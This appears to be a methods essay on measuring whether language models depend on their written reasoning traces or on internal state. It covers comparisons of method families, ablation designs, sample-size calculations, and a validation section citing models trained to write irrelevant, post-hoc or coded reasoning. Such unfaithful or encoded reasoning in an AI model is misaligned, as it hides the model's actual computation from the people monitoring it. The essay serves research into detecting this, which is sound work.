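Wang's experiments compare families of methods on two Qwen3 models and one Llama model. The trace family includes different kinds of written working, the state family steers the activations, and the computation family uses voting, checking and search. Wang chose the best method from each family on validation questions, at several budgets, and then ran it once on the test questions. The table shows results for the four standard benchmarks, with losses averaged over the three models.

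| Task | Best family | Lead over the next family | Loss from ablating the state | Loss from corrupting the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-Platinum (word problems) | state | 1.9 points | 8.6 points | 2.0 points |
| HotpotQA (facts from several documents) | trace | 2.3 points | 5.0 points | 6.3 points |
| MATH (competition problems) | computation | 3.4 points | | |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | no clear winner | 0.6 points | | |

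A set of generated tasks showed the same pattern, with leads of 0.5 to 3.2 points. On ordinary word problems, corrupting the trace while preserving the selected internal state did much less harm than ablating that state while preserving the trace. On HotpotQA, corrupting the trace did more harm. Wang concludes that researchers should study the internal state by default, except on tasks where the written steps are part of the procedure or where search dominates.

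The reversal partly reflects how Wang set up the tasks. On HotpotQA, the written plan controlled the search for documents, so a corrupted plan could keep the model from finding the facts it needed. On MATH, the setup included search and an answer checker. These conditions are legitimate, but they show what happens when a task is built around a trace or a search more than which of the two a model would rely on by itself. The losses also depend on how severe each intervention was. Mildly corrupting the text and drastically ablating the model would produce the word-problem result even if the model relied equally on the text and on what was ablated.

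Wang reports no error bars or confidence intervals, and gives a test size only for MATH (500 problems). For one model at about 58% accuracy, the difference between two independent scores on 500 problems has a standard error of 3.1 points, about the size of the lead. Testing both methods on the same problems would reduce that error, possibly by half. The expected family won for all three models on all six tasks where Wang predicted a single winner, which would rarely happen by chance. The direction of the results is therefore more credible than the size of any one lead.

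The small compute budgets also limit the conclusion. By Wang's accounting, the winning methods used 1.25 to 2.25 times as much computation as the direct-answer baseline. An ordinary trace can be a hundred times as long as a one-number answer, so the ranking may not hold for long traces.

### Writing the trace and using it

The experimenter can use separate runs to distinguish damage to how the model writes the steps from damage to how it uses them. First, the intact model and the ablated model each write a trace for every question. Then, in a new run, the model reads the question with one of the two traces and answers, with the neurons either intact or disabled from the words "The answer is" onwards.

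The answering stage has to recompute its internal state from the text. If the model instead continues directly from an ablated writing stage, its attention heads will read stored vectors that the ablated network computed, and the damage will reach the answer through the internal state as well as the words. An extra condition that also disables the neurons at the positions of a supplied trace shows how much the internal route matters.

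The table gives invented losses in percentage points, compared with the intact model, and the most likely explanation for each pattern.

| Off while writing only | Off while answering only | Off at both times | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20 | The neurons help to write the steps, and the answer then comes from the text |
| 0 | 20 | 20 | The steps don't need the neurons, but the final answer does |
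| 20 | 10 | 30 | The neurons contribute separately at each stage |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | Each stage can make up for damage to the other |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | Damage at either stage spoils the same answers |

An ablation over the whole run causes a 20-point loss in three of these rows, so this result alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

Giving the intact and ablated models the same fixed trace isolates how they use the text. If the trace ends with "= 489", attention heads can copy the answer, and the heuristic neurons may not be needed. If it stops at "647 − 158 =", the model has to do the last subtraction. If ablation lowers accuracy only with the shortened trace, that means the neurons do the calculation. If it lowers accuracy with the complete trace as well, that would suggest the ablation disrupts copying or the answer format. Ablating random neurons can help check this.

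It's best to use traces that the intact model wrote, because inserting false numbers can change how the network processes the text, as the experiments with fixed attention showed. Some ablated traces will never reach an answer. The experimenter should stop these at a set length, add "The answer is", score the result, and report how often this happened.

Ablating one step at a time can show which steps matter most. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, using models that reason in a series of internal vectors instead of words. They set one of six vectors to zero and let the computation continue, with random seeds fixed so that only the intervention could change the answer. This often changed 10–20% of the answers on GSM8K but mostly fewer than 10% on common-sense questions, and in several models a middle step mattered most. With written traces,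 the same procedure would show whether the harms from disabling the neurons at each step separately add up to the harm from disabling them throughout.

### How many questions the test needs

Suppose first that each of the four cells has its own n questions and that accuracy is near 50% in all of them. A single answer, scored 0 or 1, then has a variance of 0.25. The interaction combines four cells, so its variances add:

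standard error of I = √(4 × 0.25 / n) = 1/√n

To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 10 points at the 5% significance level, the true effect must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero. This gives

n = 2.8² / 0.10² = 784

questions per cell, or 3,136 in total. Comparing just two cells for a difference of the same size would take 392 per cell. Halving the interaction to 5 points quadruples the requirement to 3,136 per cell. With 32 questions per cell, as in the experiment by Dura and colleagues, the same calculation gives a detectable interaction of about 49 points.

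A language model can answer the same question in every condition, which usually helps a lot. For each question, the experimenter calculates

d = (right with trace, intact − right with trace, disabled) − (right direct, intact − right direct, disabled)

where "right" is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The interaction is the average of d, and its standard error is the standard deviation of d divided by √n. If the results in every pair of conditions have the same correlation r, the number of questions becomes

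n = 784 × (1 − r)

With r = 0.5, the test needs 392 questions, each answered four times. Even with r = 0, it needs 784 different questions instead of 3,136. Greenblatt used paired tests because a model tends to solve mostly the same problems with and without filler.

The correlations won't all be equal in practice, so a pilot should estimate the variance of d directly. Suppose d is 0 for 80% of the questions, +1 for 15% and −1 for 5%. The interaction is then 10 points, the variance of d is 0.19, and about 149 questions suffice. If the ablation helps on many questions and hurts on many others, d varies more and the test needs more questions. In one of Brauer and colleagues' tasks, filler turned 135 of 1,500 answers from wrong to right, but the net gain was about three points, so many other answers must have gone from right to wrong.

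These numbers assume that the questions are independent. Eight hundred versions of the library problem with different numbers don't count as 800 independent questions, so the analysis should group versions of the same story. If the model samples its traces, using several per question makes the estimate for that question more precise, but it doesn't replace adding more questions. Adding questions, in turn, doesn't make up for having only a few random sets of neurons.

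With 784 independent questions per cell, the 95% confidence interval extends 7 points either side of the estimate, so an estimate of zero does not rule out an interaction of 6 points. A test without pairing needs about 3,400 questions per cell to have 80% power to show that the interaction is smaller than 5 points in either direction, if the true interaction is zero.

### Checking the test on a known case

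The protocol should produce the correct result on a model whose reasoning traces the experimenter has designed. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) trained such models from OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model. One learned to write reasoning about an unrelated task and then give the right answer, for example working through a calendar problem before answering a question about a string of 0s and 1s. Another was given the correct answer in the prompt and learned to write a justification for it. A third learned to write its reasoning in a code.

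They scored each model by how the probability of its answer changed when they removed the trace, paraphrased it, or replaced it with irrelevant reasoning of the same length. For the replacement, the score is

(log p − log p′) / −(log p + log p′)

where p is the original probability and p′ the probability after the change. In an ordinary model the score should be positive, and in the model trained on irrelevant reasoning it should be near zero, because one irrelevant text is as good as another. The scores moved broadly as expected during training, though the models trained on irrelevant or coded reasoning had trouble keeping their accuracy.

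The formula is very sensitive near certainty. A fall from 99% to 90% scores 0.83, almost as much as a fall from 90% to 10%, which scores 0.91. The library test should therefore use the trained models but keep its own measures.

An experimenter could train a copy of Llama 3 to write an irrelevant calendar calculation before answering library problems, then select its heuristic neurons again, since training may have changed them. Disabling these neurons should do as much harm with the model's own calculation as with another irrelevant trace of equal length. If it does more harm with the model's own, something other than relevant content is causing the interaction, perhaps damage to the model's writing of the trace. The total interaction, measured against direct answers, may not be zero, because the irrelevant tokens still add forward passes.

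As a second check, disabling arithmetic neurons should make little difference in either mode when the prompt contains the answer, because the model doesn't have to calculate it.

A test too weak to detect anything would pass both checks, so the protocol also needs a case with a real interaction. The complete fixed trace can provide one if the neurons are disabled only while the model answers. Accuracy should stay high with the trace because the model can copy the answer from "= 489" in the text, but direct answers should still become less accurate. If disabling the neurons lowers direct-answer accuracy by 20 points, the test should find an interaction close to −20.
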